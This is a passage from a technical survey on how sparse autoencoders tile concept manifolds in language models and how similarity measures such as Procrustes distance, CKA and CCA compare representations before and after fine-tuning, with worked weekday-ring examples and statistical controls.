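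They trained small SAEs on points from a circle and observed the tiling directly. As the number of latents rose from 4 to 8 to 24, each latent fired on a shorter arc and the loss fell slightly. The loss levelled off only after dozens of latents had been added. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and the loss on a manifold with $n$ latents falls as $n^{-\beta}$, the manifold starts to crowd out other features when $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$. In a simulation with a single manifold and $\beta$ far below $\alpha$, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

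That result probably overstates the problem for language models. The circle's points all had the same length, whereas real features also vary in intensity. When Michaud and colleagues let the length vary between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving at about $2d$ latents, two for each dimension. They also looked for tight tiling in Gemma Scope. Neighbouring tiles should have decoder directions with a cosine similarity close to 1, but they found few such pairs. In the one SAE they inspected, each latent whose nearest neighbour had a cosine similarity above 0.97 was paired with a latent that never fired.

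In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found that SAEs tile a curve in a real model, but that a bigger dictionary doesn't always use more tiles. Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks how many characters it has read since the last line break, which helps it predict the next break. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and six dimensions hold 95% of its variance. Ten latents tile this curve, with about two active at most counts, and each covers a longer stretch than the one before it. Dictionaries of three sizes learned nearly the same tiles. There was some further splitting, since three latents covered roughly the same range of counts but responded differently to the width of the line.

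### Nine manifolds in Llama-3.1-8B

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test, using activations from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B for nine concepts. Days form a circle, years a helix, colours a bowl-shaped surface and places a branching tree. Temperature, age, formality, sentence length and political bias each vary along a single line or curve. For five of the nine concepts, moving activations step by step between centroids changed the model's predictions smoothly, for example from "cold" towards "hot".

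They then trained L1, BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs on 500 million tokens. TopK keeps a fixed number of latents for every activation, JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold, and a Matryoshka SAE trains nested dictionaries so that the smaller ones also reconstruct activations well. The SAEs had 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and the main analysis used only those that explained more than 85% of the variance in activations.

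An SAE could represent a manifold in three ways. In capture, a few latents span the manifold's subspace, and all of them help reconstruct every point. In shattering, each latent covers its own region and rarely fires with the others. Dilution lies between these, with many overlapping latents and no small group that can reconstruct the manifold by itself. To tell which occurs, Bhalla and colleagues add latents one at a time, each time choosing the one whose direction explains the most remaining variance, and measure how much of the manifold the chosen latents reconstruct. Under capture, this amount should level off once the number of latents reaches the dimension of the manifold's subspace, which is two for a circle.

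The score, averaged over manifolds and SAE types, kept rising well past that point, which indicates dilution. Dilution doesn't explain all of the excess, because non-negative latents may need two directions for each dimension even when they capture a manifold perfectly. But Bhalla and colleagues report that the latents involved often outnumber the dimensions by about ten to one, and this effect would account for only two to one.

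Some latents cover several separate stretches of the manifold. Most of the SAEs represent years with a combination of latents for the final digit, which fire once every ten years, and latents for the decade. Temperature is simpler. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* shows a latent labelled as cold weather at one end of the curve and another labelled as extreme heat at the other. Both labels are accurate, but neither indicates that the two latents belong to the same scale.

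### Different latents, similar geometry

Features can tile a ring in many ways, and two SAEs may tile the same ring differently. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on one part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. Only 30% of the features appeared under different seeds. TopK SAEs were less stable than those with an L1 penalty, even at the same sparsity. A researcher who trains one SAE on the base model and another on the fine-tuned model should therefore expect many unmatched latents even if fine-tuning did nothing.

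Bhalla and colleagues compared their SAEs with one another. The decoder directions matched poorly, and the latents' activities on random text matched only slightly better, but the activities matched strongly on inputs from a single manifold. Individual latents therefore differ between SAEs, while the geometry they jointly encode is much more consistent. Some of this agreement is inevitable, since any SAE that reconstructs the activations well must preserve their geometry in some form. The agreement is still useful for model diffing, because a shape recovered from a group of latents should depend less on the training run than the individual latents do.

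*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion across several models and types of SAE. The latents that change from seed to seed are concentrated in subspaces that recur, so the SAEs seem to use different axes for the same region. However, these latents contribute little to reconstruction or prediction, and most respond to rare surface details of the text. Curved concepts such as weekdays may account for only part of the instability.

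### One rotation, many changed latents

Suppose $n$ latents tile a ring in the plane of two perpendicular unit vectors, $u_1$ and $u_2$. Latent $j$ points in the direction

$$d_j = \cos\theta_j\, u_1 + \sin\theta_j\, u_2, \qquad \theta_j = \frac{2\pi j}{n}$$

Fine-tuning then turns the whole plane by an angle $t$ into two new dimensions, $w_1$ and $w_2$, which are perpendicular to the old plane and to each other. The axis $u_1$ becomes $\cos t\, u_1 + \sin t\, w_1$, and $u_2$ becomes $\cos t\, u_2 + \sin t\, w_2$. Each latent keeps its position on the ring, so its new direction $d'_j$ is the same mixture of the new axes. The cosine between its old and new directions is

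$$d_j \cdot d'_j = \cos t\,(\cos^2\theta_j + \sin^2\theta_j) = \cos t$$

The cosine does not depend on the position $\theta_j$, so it is the same for every latent. With 24 latents and a turn of 30 degrees, a list of changed features has 24 entries, each with a cosine of 0.87, although only one rotation occurred. With seven latents, the same rotation produces seven entries. The ring keeps its shape, so Monday is as far from Tuesday as before.

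The result also depends on the cut-off. If a latent counts as changed when its cosine is below 0.9, all 24 qualify, but with a cut-off of 0.8 none do. Relative decoder norm, which Kassem and colleagues use to select latents, is 0.5 for all 24 because no direction changed length.

A tilt can be even more misleading. If $u_1$ stays fixed and only $u_2$ turns, the cosine is $\cos^2\theta_j + \sin^2\theta_j \cos t$, which ranges from 1 for latents along $u_1$ to 0.87 for latents along $u_2$. A researcher could conclude that fine-tuning changed the representations of some days but not others, when the whole ring had tilted rigidly.

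These calculations assume perfect tiles. With the diluted representations that Bhalla and colleagues found, the cosines would probably scatter around these values, making the common cause harder to notice.

### Grouping latents into manifolds

A list of latents would be easier to interpret if the researcher knew which ones belonged together. Bhalla and colleagues propose a procedure that finds the groups without being told which concepts to look for:

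1. Run many activations through the SAE and record only whether each latent is on ($s_i = 1$) or off ($s_i = -1$).
2. Fit an Ising model, a statistical model from physics for many interacting two-state units: $p(s) \propto \exp\left(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}s_is_j + \sum_i h_is_i\right)$. The term $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ fires overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures how strongly latents $i$ and $j$ depend on each other once all the other latents are taken into account.
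3. Link each pair of latents with strength $|J_{ij}|$, and use the Louvain algorithm to find groups with strong links inside them.
4. Apply principal component analysis to the latents' activities in each group, and keep the group if a few dimensions hold most of the variance.
5. Project the model's activations onto the subspace that the group's decoder directions span, and inspect the shape.

The third step ignores the sign of the coupling because both signs can indicate a shared manifold. Latents that jointly span a ring fire together and have positive couplings, while latents that each cover one day exclude one another and have negative couplings.

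Decoder directions are a poor guide to which latents share a manifold, since latents on opposite sides of a ring point in opposite directions. Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of similarity on nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperature. Ising couplings and conditional firing probabilities (how likely one latent is to fire when another does) separated the three concepts best, while decoder cosine similarity failed to separate them. The test was small, and the researchers had picked the latents for their strong links to known manifolds.

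They then ran the procedure on a BatchTopK SAE with 32,768 latents. It recovered manifolds for temperature, colours and political bias, as well as one they had not been looking for, which represents the degree of error or imprecision in scientific measurements. This is a good sign for model diffing, where the researcher may not know which concept changed.

The procedure works worst under dilution, the regime where real SAEs seem to operate, because a manifold's latents then have both positive and negative couplings and don't form clear groups. Latents that respond to several concepts also link groups that should be separate. Bhalla and colleagues regard the procedure as a workaround until better methods exist.

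*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* gives further reason for caution. It tested methods on synthetic data with 128 known features, half of them curved, and scored how well each method rebuilt the features, with 1 as a perfect score. Single SAE latents scored 0.36. Two methods of grouping latents after training raised this to 0.60 and 0.65 when the features occurred independently, but only to 0.41 and 0.59 when some features tended to occur together, as concepts do in real text. Neither method used an Ising model, but the researchers had tried Ising-style couplings while comparing vision models and reported little success.

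The alternative is to learn the groups during training, as the block crosscoder does. Its single-model counterpart, the block-sparse featurizer, scored 0.77 in both conditions of that experiment. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 0.93 to 0.97 on its own synthetic shapes, against about 0.53 for a TopK SAE. But in the 128-feature experiment, some manifolds were still split between two blocks, and which ones varied with the random seed.

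### Grouping latents in two models

No published study appears to have run the Ising procedure on a base language model and its fine-tuned version. The simplest way to extend the method to this case would be to use a crosscoder. Each latent has one activity for both models, so a single Ising fit would give one set of groups. For each group, the researcher would then compare the subspaces spanned by the decoder directions in the two models. In the rotated ring example, the 24 latents would form one group, and the comparison would give one angle of 30 degrees.

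This approach would inherit the crosscoder's faults. For example, a latent that wrongly appears exclusive to one model would add a dimension to the group in that model only, so the manifold would seem to have grown. The couplings would also be hard to fit, since 32,768 latents form about 537 million pairs, and a concept that appears rarely in the text would provide little evidence about its couplings.

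The researcher could instead train a separate SAE on each model, find groups in each, and match the groups by where they fire in the same text. This would need a baseline, such as a second SAE trained on the base model with a different seed, to show how much the groups vary without fine-tuning. The SAEs should also have the same sparsity. In Bhalla and colleagues' synthetic data, the same manifolds went from shattering to capture to dilution as the number of active latents increased, so a difference in sparsity could be mistaken for an effect of fine-tuning.

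In the closest published case, *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* compares two vision models, DINOv3 and CLIP, using a block crosscoder with 4,096 shared blocks and 2,048 reserved for each model. On synthetic data, unrelated features of the two models shared a block much less often when some blocks were reserved for each model. On the real models, the crosscoder recovered 82% of the blocks that a separate featurizer had found in DINOv3, but only 53% of those found in CLIP. It is unclear whether CLIP's features are mostly a subset of DINOv3's or are simply harder to recover. The two models were also trained separately, so the result is weak evidence about fine-tuning.

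### Matching split latents by optimal transport

Researchers can also keep latents as the unit and allow one latent to match several. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, do this with optimal transport, a method for moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. Each latent has a weight proportional to its energy, the average of its squared activity. The cost of moving weight from latent $j$ in one SAE to latent $k$ in the other is

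$$c_{jk} = 2(1 - \rho_{jk}), \qquad \rho_{jk} = \frac{\overline{h_j h_k}}{\sqrt{E_j E_k}}$$

where $h_j$ and $h_k$ are the two latents' activities on the same token, the bar marks an average over tokens, and $E_j$ and $E_k$ are the two energies. The cost is 0 if the activities are always proportional and 2 if the latents never fire together. The method finds the cheapest plan that moves all the weight, with an added term that spreads the weight more evenly. The fraction of $j$'s weight that goes to $k$ then measures how far $k$ corresponds to $j$.

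Suppose one SAE has a single latent for a concept, and the other divides the concept among four latents that fire on separate inputs with equal energy. Each of the four has a $\rho$ of 0.5 with the single latent, so a search for the closest match would find four weak candidates. If the plan matches the single latent only to these four, it sends a quarter of that latent's weight to each, and together they account for all of it.

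Suvorikova and colleagues trained SAEs with different seeds on a very small language model. Two latents from different SAEs both responded to "mom", "dad" and "my". The plan sent 98.75% of the first latent's weight to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second's weight. The second latent therefore covers most of what the first does and a good deal more, which a yes-or-no match would not show.

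The fractions depend on the text and on how strongly the added term spreads the weight. The average cost between the same SAEs was about 2.6% higher on stories about families than on stories about animals. Two latents with similar fractions may still affect the model's output differently. All the experiments compared SAEs trained on one model, so applying the method to a base model and its fine-tuned version would be another extension.

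On the rotated ring, the cost above would be zero if both SAEs tiled the ring the same way, because every latent still fires on the same tokens. The method also allows a cost based on decoder directions, $2(1 - d_j \cdot d'_k)$. Without the spreading term, the average cost for a 30-degree turn would then be 0.27 whether the ring had seven latents or 24. However, 24 unrelated latents that each turned 30 degrees in a different direction could also produce an average of 0.27.

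## Measuring the difference between two shapes

A researcher has to compare whole sets of points, or the subspaces that contain them, to distinguish a ring that rotated as a whole from unrelated latents that rotated separately. Several measures make this comparison, but each stays the same under certain changes, usually by design.

### Seven weekdays and four changes

Suppose a researcher runs $n$ inputs through the base model and stores the activations from one layer in a matrix $X$, with one row $x_i$ for each input and $D$ columns. The fine-tuned model gives a second matrix, $Y$. The rows are matched if row $i$ comes from the same input in both matrices, which is automatic when both models process the same text. The rows can also be centroids, as long as row $i$ represents the same concept value in both.

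As a worked example, let the rows of $X$ be seven weekday centroids, evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1:

$$x_i = \left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi i}{7},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi i}{7},\ 0, \ldots, 0\right), \qquad i = 0 \text{ (Monday)}, \ldots, 6 \text{ (Sunday)}$$

Fine-tuning might change this ring in any of four ways:

- **Turned:** the ring turns within its plane by one day, so Monday is now where Tuesday was.
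- **Relocated:** the ring keeps its shape but moves to a plane orthogonal to the old one.
- **Squashed:** the ring shrinks to half its size along one axis and becomes an ellipse.
- **Reordered:** day $i$ moves to where day $2i$ (mod 7) was. Monday stays put, Tuesday takes Wednesday's old place, Wednesday takes Friday's, and so on. The same seven positions are occupied, but consecutive days are no longer neighbours.

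### Displacement of matched centroids

The simplest measure is the average distance that the points moved:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \|y_i - x_i\|$$

This measure is zero only if every point stayed where it was. It is $2\sin(\pi/7) \approx 0.87$ for the turned ring, $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ for the relocated one, 0.31 for the squashed one and 1.25 for the reordered one. It therefore treats reordering as a smaller change than relocation, although only reordering destroys the calendar order. Reversing the direction of the week while keeping Monday fixed gives exactly the same value as reordering.

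Displacement also assumes that the two models share coordinates. If the whole layer may have rotated, the researcher can fit a rotation on unrelated text and apply it to $Y$ before measuring displacement.

### Overlap between subspaces

Sometimes the question is only whether a concept still occupies the same directions. Let $U$ and $V$ be $D \times k$ matrices whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the two subspaces, such as the planes of the two rings. The projector overlap is

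$$S = \frac{1}{k}\|U^\top V\|_F^2 = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \cos^2\vartheta_j$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The $\vartheta_j$ are the principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. The second is the smallest angle available among vectors perpendicular to that first pair, and so on. Their cosines are the singular values of $U^\top V$. Wang and colleagues, who use this overlap to compare charts, also report a projection distance, $d = \sqrt{\sum_j \sin^2\vartheta_j}$. It contains the same information, because $S = 1 - d^2/k$.

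The overlap depends on the subspace, not on where the points lie in it. It is 0 for the relocated ring and 1 for the other three, including the reordered one. A plane that turns by 30 degrees into two new dimensions has an overlap of 0.75 with its old position, whether an SAE tiles the ring with seven latents or 24.

Because the overlap is an average, different sets of principal angles can give the same value. Two planes that share one axis and are otherwise perpendicular have an overlap of 0.5, and so do two planes whose principal angles are both 45 degrees. Reporting the angles as well removes the ambiguity. Papers also differ in what they average. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how Llama adds days, months and hours, averages the cosines instead of their squares. If both principal angles are 60 degrees, averaging the cosines gives 0.5 and averaging their squares gives 0.25.

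### Procrustes distance

Procrustes distance compares the shapes of two matched sets of points. It first rotates or reflects one set to fit the other as closely as possible, then measures the remaining difference:

$$\rho^2 = \min_{Q}\sum_i \|x_i - Q y_i\|^2 = \|X\|_F^2 + \|Y\|_F^2 - 2\|X^\top Y\|_*$$

Here $Q$ ranges over all rotations and reflections, and $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (Pospisil, Larsen and colleagues, 2023) derives the second form, which removes the need to search for the best $Q$.

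For the squashed ring, the formula gives $7 + 4.375 - 2 \times 5.25 = 0.875$. It gives 0 for the turned and relocated rings. For the reordered ring, $X^\top Y$ is zero, so the squared distance is $7 + 7 = 14$ and no rotation reduces it. The squared displacements of the relocated ring also add up to 14 before any rotation, but the best rotation reduces that total to 0.

A ring of weekdays in reverse order is a mirror image of the original, so the Procrustes distance between the two is zero. Forbidding reflections would not change this, because in three or more dimensions a rotation can turn a flat ring over.

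The distance does respond to size, so a ring shrunk to half its radius scores 1.75. Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, also define a version that disregards size:

$$\theta = \arccos\frac{\|X^\top Y\|_*}{\|X\|_F\,\|Y\|_F}$$

This angle is 0 for the shrunken ring and 18 degrees for the squashed one. Both versions satisfy the triangle inequality, which is useful for following a model through training. If checkpoint A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C. The usual similarity scores, including the two described next, don't guarantee this.

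### Gram matrices and CKA

Another way to remove the effect of rotation is to describe each set of points by the inner products between them. The Gram matrix $K = XX^\top$ contains the inner product of every pair of points, $K_{ij} = x_i \cdot x_j$. For the original ring, the entries are 1 for a day with itself, 0.62 for neighbouring days, −0.22 for days two apart and −0.90 for days three apart. Rotating all the points together doesn't change any of these entries.

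When two models receive the same inputs, the entry for a given pair of inputs, such as Monday and Tuesday, is in the same place in both Gram matrices. A researcher can therefore compare the matrices entry by entry without aligning the two spaces. The activations can also differ in length, as *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) points out, because both Gram matrices are $n \times n$ for $n$ inputs. Procrustes distance uses the same information. In *Knowledge Distillation Through Geometry-Aware Representational Alignment*, Bhattarai, Amjad and colleagues (2025) prove that it is zero exactly when the two Gram matrices are equal. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) relates it to the Bures distance, an established distance between such matrices.

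Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) treats each Gram matrix as one long vector and takes the cosine between them. With $L = YY^\top$, and with the mean already subtracted from each set of points,

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}^2}\sqrt{\sum_{ij} L_{ij}^2}} = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

CKA is 1 for the turned and relocated rings, and would also be 1 for a ring of a different size. It is 0.86 for the squashed ring. In the reordered ring, the entry for neighbouring days falls from 0.62 to −0.22, and the other entries change places similarly. The products $K_{ij}L_{ij}$ then sum to 0, so CKA is 0.

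Directions with high variance dominate the score because the formula squares their contribution. Suppose the inputs also vary along a third direction, unrelated to the weekday, with ten times the variance of either axis of the ring. If fine-tuning reorders the days but doesn't change that direction, CKA is $100/102 \approx 0.98$. A CKA near 1 for a whole layer is therefore weak evidence about any one concept, and a researcher interested in weekdays should compute CKA on the weekday centroids.

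### Canonical correlation analysis

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of $X$'s columns and a weighted sum of $Y$'s columns that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. It then repeats the search with sums uncorrelated with those it has already found. If the correlations are $\rho_1, \ldots, \rho_k$, a common summary is

$$R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \rho_j^2 = \frac{1}{k}\|Q_Y^\top Q_X\|_F^2$$

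where the columns of $Q_X$ and $Q_Y$ are perpendicular unit vectors with the same span as the columns of $X$ and $Y$.

CCA compares patterns across the inputs, while the similar-looking projector overlap compares directions in activation space. The relocated ring has an overlap of 0 and a CCA of 1, because its days vary in the same pattern but along new directions. The reordered ring has an overlap of 1 and a CCA of 0.

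CCA is also unaffected by any invertible linear map, so it is 1 for the squashed ring and would still be 1 if the ring were a hundred times narrower. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), which brought CKA into common use for neural networks, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues argue that CCA ignores too much. How a network trains depends on the scale of its activations, and networks trained from different starting points tend to have similar high-variance directions. In their experiments, CKA matched corresponding layers of separately trained networks where earlier measures failed.

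They also prove that any measure with this property gives the same score to every pair of representations with at least as many independent dimensions as inputs. This affects the weekday centroids. Seven points with their mean subtracted span at most six dimensions, and with a little noise they fill all six in both models, so CCA is 1 whatever fine-tuning did. The values above hold only because the example puts each ring exactly in a plane. A variant called SVCCA is usable here because it keeps only the leading principal components before applying CCA, but *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) notes that the result can depend on which subspace it keeps.

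### Comparing shapes without matched inputs

Sometimes there is no natural pairing, for example when each model writes its own answers and the researcher compares the two clouds of activations. Gromov-Wasserstein distance handles this case by searching for the pairing that makes the internal relations of the two clouds agree best. In the form that uses inner products,

$$\mathrm{GW}^2 = \min_{\pi}\sum_{i,j,k,l}\left(K_{ij} - L_{kl}\right)^2 \pi_{ik}\,\pi_{jl}$$

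where $\pi_{ik}$ is the share of the total weight that pairs point $i$ in one model with point $k$ in the other, and every point has the same total weight. The more common form uses distances between points instead of inner products. Soubrier, Woollard and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Procrustes distances*, discuss both and note that neither can distinguish a shape from its mirror image.

If the inputs are matched, the researcher can skip the search and pair each point with itself. The formula then reduces to the average squared difference between the two Gram matrices:

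$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\left(K_{ij} - L_{ij}\right)^2$$

This is never smaller than the minimum over all pairings. *Preserve and Sculpt* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this bound and uses it when fine-tuning CLIP. The training penalises changes in the Gram matrix so that images keep their relations to one another.

For the squashed ring, the square root of this quantity is 0.375, and no other pairing gives a smaller value. For the reordered ring, it is 1 when the days are paired correctly but 0 when any pairing is allowed, because the days still occupy the same seven positions. Gromov-Wasserstein distance therefore does not detect a change that matters to a researcher studying the order of the days.

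Gromov-Wasserstein distance is also slow to compute, since finding the best pairing is NP-hard in general. In *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026) collected answers from 32 language models to the same 10,000 prompts and converted each answer to a vector with a separate embedding model. When they measured the average distance between answers to the same prompt, 21 of the 32 models were closest to a model from the same family. When they used Gromov-Wasserstein distance, which they could compute for only 256 prompts, 14 were. The lower number may be partly due to the smaller sample, or to discarding the answers' absolute positions as well as their pairing by prompt. The two measures ranked pairs of models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.77.

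The four changes to the ring score as follows:

| Measure | Turned | Relocated | Squashed | Reordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean displacement | 0.87 | 1.41 | 0.31 | 1.25 |
| Projector overlap | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Squared Procrustes distance (total) | 0 | 0 | 0.875 | 14 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 1 | 0.86 | 0 |
| CCA (within each ring's plane) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gromov-Wasserstein (inner products) | 0 | 0 | 0.375 | 0 |

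Only displacement detects the turned ring, but no single measure identifies the kind of change. Reporting displacement, overlap and Procrustes distance together distinguishes a turn within the plane, which changes only displacement, from a relocation, which also lowers overlap, and from a change of shape, which raises Procrustes distance. Effective rank and persistent homology instead describe a cloud's dimension and its holes, and neither requires paired points.

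### What centring hides

Procrustes distance, CKA and CCA normally start by subtracting the mean from each set of points. Suppose fine-tuning adds the same vector $v$, of length 5, to the activations for all seven days. The mean also moves by $v$, so subtracting it removes the change. The displacement is 5, but the Procrustes distance is 0 and CKA is 1. Subspace overlap is also unchanged if the researcher finds the subspaces by principal component analysis, which subtracts the mean too.

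Fine-tuning that worked like a permanent steering vector, adding the same vector to every representation, could change a model's behaviour without changing any of the centred measures. Bhattarai and colleagues use a similar shift to show that CKA can miss large differences between Gram matrices. They shrink a cloud of points and move every point by the same amount in a new direction.

Leaving out the centring step creates the opposite problem. If both models' activations share an offset three times the radius of the ring, perpendicular to its plane, uncentred CKA is 0.99 even for the reordered ring, because the offset dominates every inner product. It is better to centre the points and report the shift separately. The total squared displacement splits exactly into these two parts:

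$$\sum_i \|y_i - x_i\|^2 = n\|\bar y - \bar x\|^2 + \sum_i \|(y_i - \bar y) - (x_i - \bar x)\|^2$$

The first term is the shift of the whole cloud, and the second is the movement of points relative to its centre.

### The chance level of an overlap

An overlap of 0.1 may sound small, but whether it is small depends on the dimensions involved. Two random $k$-dimensional subspaces of a $D$-dimensional space have an expected overlap of exactly $k/D$. To see why, write the overlap as $\frac{1}{k}\mathrm{tr}(P_U P_V)$, where $P_U = UU^\top$ and $P_V = VV^\top$ project onto the two subspaces. If the second subspace is equally likely to point anywhere, its average projector must treat every direction alike, so it is a multiple of the identity matrix. Its trace is $k$, so the multiple is $k/D$. The expected overlap is then

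$$\frac{1}{k}\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(P_U \cdot \frac{k}{D} I\right) = \frac{1}{k}\cdot\frac{k}{D}\cdot k = \frac{k}{D}$$

*Connecting Parameter Magnitudes and Hessian Eigenspaces at Scale using Sketched Methods* (2025) compares several subspace measures and recommends this overlap, partly because its baseline is simple. In about a thousand dimensions or more, the overlap between random subspaces stays very close to its expected value. Some alternatives, such as those that depend only on the largest angle, give similarities near zero for almost any pair of subspaces in a large space.

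Two planes in 4,096 dimensions have an expected overlap of 0.0005 by chance, so an overlap of 0.1 is 200 times the chance level. But charts like those of Wang and colleagues lie in the space of a few selected MLP units, not in the whole layer. Two ten-dimensional charts built on the same 50 units would have an expected overlap of 0.2 by chance, so an overlap of 0.1 would be below the chance level.

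Angles also need to be compared with what chance would produce. *Multi-faceted Neuroimaging Data Integration via Analysis of Subspaces* (2024), a brain-imaging paper, warns that similar subspaces can have principal angles that look large, so it compares each angle with those between a fixed subspace and random directions. In 5,120 dimensions, a random direction typically makes an angle of about 88 degrees with a four-dimensional subspace, so an angle of 60 degrees would be strong evidence of a relationship.

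An overlap above chance is still weak evidence that two concepts are related, because activations don't spread evenly over all directions. Subspaces computed from the same layer tend to share its few high-variance directions even when their concepts have little in common. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives an example from a single model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. For each of four subject areas, Nadaf computed a four-dimensional subspace that separates a reckless persona from a cautious one. The average overlap between areas was 0.513, which is 657 times the chance level of 4/5,120. But subspaces for writing style, built in the same way, had an overlap of 0.801, so the persona overlap did not show that there was anything special about personas. Nadaf therefore also measured the overlap between the shared persona subspace and the shared style subspace,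 which was 0.182.

The same $k/D$ baseline applies to the share of a layer's variance that falls within a subspace. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) proves this for a general class of matrices and notes that taking logarithms can mislead. If two random subspaces capture 0.5 and 1.5 times the expected share, their average ratio is 1, but their average $\log_2$ ratio is −0.21. A typical random subspace can therefore score slightly below zero on a logarithmic scale.

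### Too few inputs, too many dimensions

Similarity scores can be high for unrelated data when there are few inputs. For example, suppose the representations of two models are independent sets of seven random unit vectors in 4,096 dimensions. Random vectors in such a large space are almost perpendicular, so both Gram matrices are close to the identity matrix. CKA is then above 0.99 and Procrustes distance is close to zero.

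*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that this baseline grows with the ratio of dimensions to inputs. For $n$ inputs of noise spread evenly over $D$ dimensions, CKA is roughly $D/(D+n)$, so even 1,000 inputs in 4,096 dimensions would give about 0.8. Real activations concentrate in fewer dimensions, which lowers the figure by an amount the researcher has to measure.

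One check is to shuffle the rows of $Y$, so that Monday in one model is paired with, say, Friday in the other, and recompute the score many times. A real correspondence should score higher than nearly all the shuffles. The score can then be rescaled so that values typical of shuffled data count as zero. After this correction, much of the similarity that earlier work had reported between vision and language models disappeared under global measures such as CKA, but agreement about which inputs are each other's nearest neighbours remained.

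Shuffling has limited power with only seven days. Of the 5,040 possible orders, 14 reproduce a perfect ring exactly (seven rotations, each with or without a reversal), so the p-value can never fall below 1 in 360.

Procrustes distance has a related fault, because the best rotation can fit the noise. Pospisil and colleagues show that with few inputs and many dimensions, the estimated distance between two very different representations is too small. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of inputs, so halving it takes four times as many inputs. If the number of dimensions doubles, keeping the error the same takes two to four times as many inputs. In one of Williams and colleagues' experiments on image networks, the estimated distance was still rising at 10,000 images.

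Searching for the best-matching pair of layers adds a further bias. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs of layers, and the highest of 1,024 noisy scores will be high even if the models' representations are unrelated. Gröger and colleagues correct for this by also taking the maximum over all layer pairs in each shuffle. Researchers comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version can pair each layer with its counterpart, but the same bias returns if they report only the layer that changed most.

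### Controls for a fine-tuned model

Shuffling tests whether two representations are related. A fine-tuned model's representations are nearly always related to its base model's, so passing this test is expected. It is harder to determine whether the measured difference is larger than it would have been if fine-tuning had not changed the concept.

Suppose the ring has a radius of 1 and each sentence's activation lies about 1 unit from its day's centroid. Averaging over 20 sentences leaves an error of about $1/\sqrt{20} \approx 0.22$ in each centroid. Two centroids computed from different sets of 20 sentences would then be about 0.32 apart even in the same model, which is as large as the average displacement of the squashed ring.

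Using the same sentences in both models removes much of this error from the displacement, since a sentence's peculiarities probably appear in both, but it does not show whether the result would hold for other sentences. To test that, the researcher can split the sentences into two halves and compute a ring from each half in each model. The difference between the base model's two rings shows how much the ring varies with the choice of sentences. A difference between the base model's ring from one half and the fine-tuned model's ring from the other is evidence of a change only if it is clearly larger than that variation.

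Split halves can also correct the estimate for noise. If $\delta_i^A$ and $\delta_i^B$ are the displacements of day $i$ measured on the two halves, their inner product $\delta_i^A \cdot \delta_i^B$ averages to the true squared displacement, because independent errors cancel. Squaring a single noisy displacement would add its squared error. Pospisil and colleagues use the same idea, with two recordings of each input, for networks whose responses vary from run to run.

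Subspaces need this control as much as points do. If the second and third principal components of the centroids have nearly equal variance, the plane fitted to one half of the sentences may have its second axis along the second component, while the plane fitted to the other half has it along the third. The overlap between the two planes would then be about 0.5 even without fine-tuning.

Split halves say nothing about the randomness of training, which the researcher can measure by fine-tuning the base model a second time with another seed. If the two runs share a real displacement of squared length $c^2$, and each also drifts independently by a squared length of $r^2$, then the squared distance from the base model to either run is about $c^2 + r^2$, while the squared distance between the two runs is about $2r^2$. This gives

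$$c^2 \approx d(\text{base}, \text{run 1})^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\, d(\text{run 1}, \text{run 2})^2$$

If a centroid lies 0.5 from its base position in each run and the two runs are 0.7 apart, $c^2$ is only about 0.005, so nearly all the movement is drift. If the runs are 0.2 apart, $c^2$ is 0.23, and most of the movement is a repeatable effect of the training data and method. A third run, on neutral text of the same length, would help separate the effect of the data's content from the effect of any further training.

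## Ordered concepts before and after instruction tuning

When researchers know a concept's values in advance, as with numbers or dates, they can build its manifold in a base model and in the instruction-tuned version and compare the two. Published comparisons have mostly found similar shapes in both models. It is less clear whether the shapes also keep their directions, and this seems to depend on the text the models are given.

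### From labelled text to a tested shape

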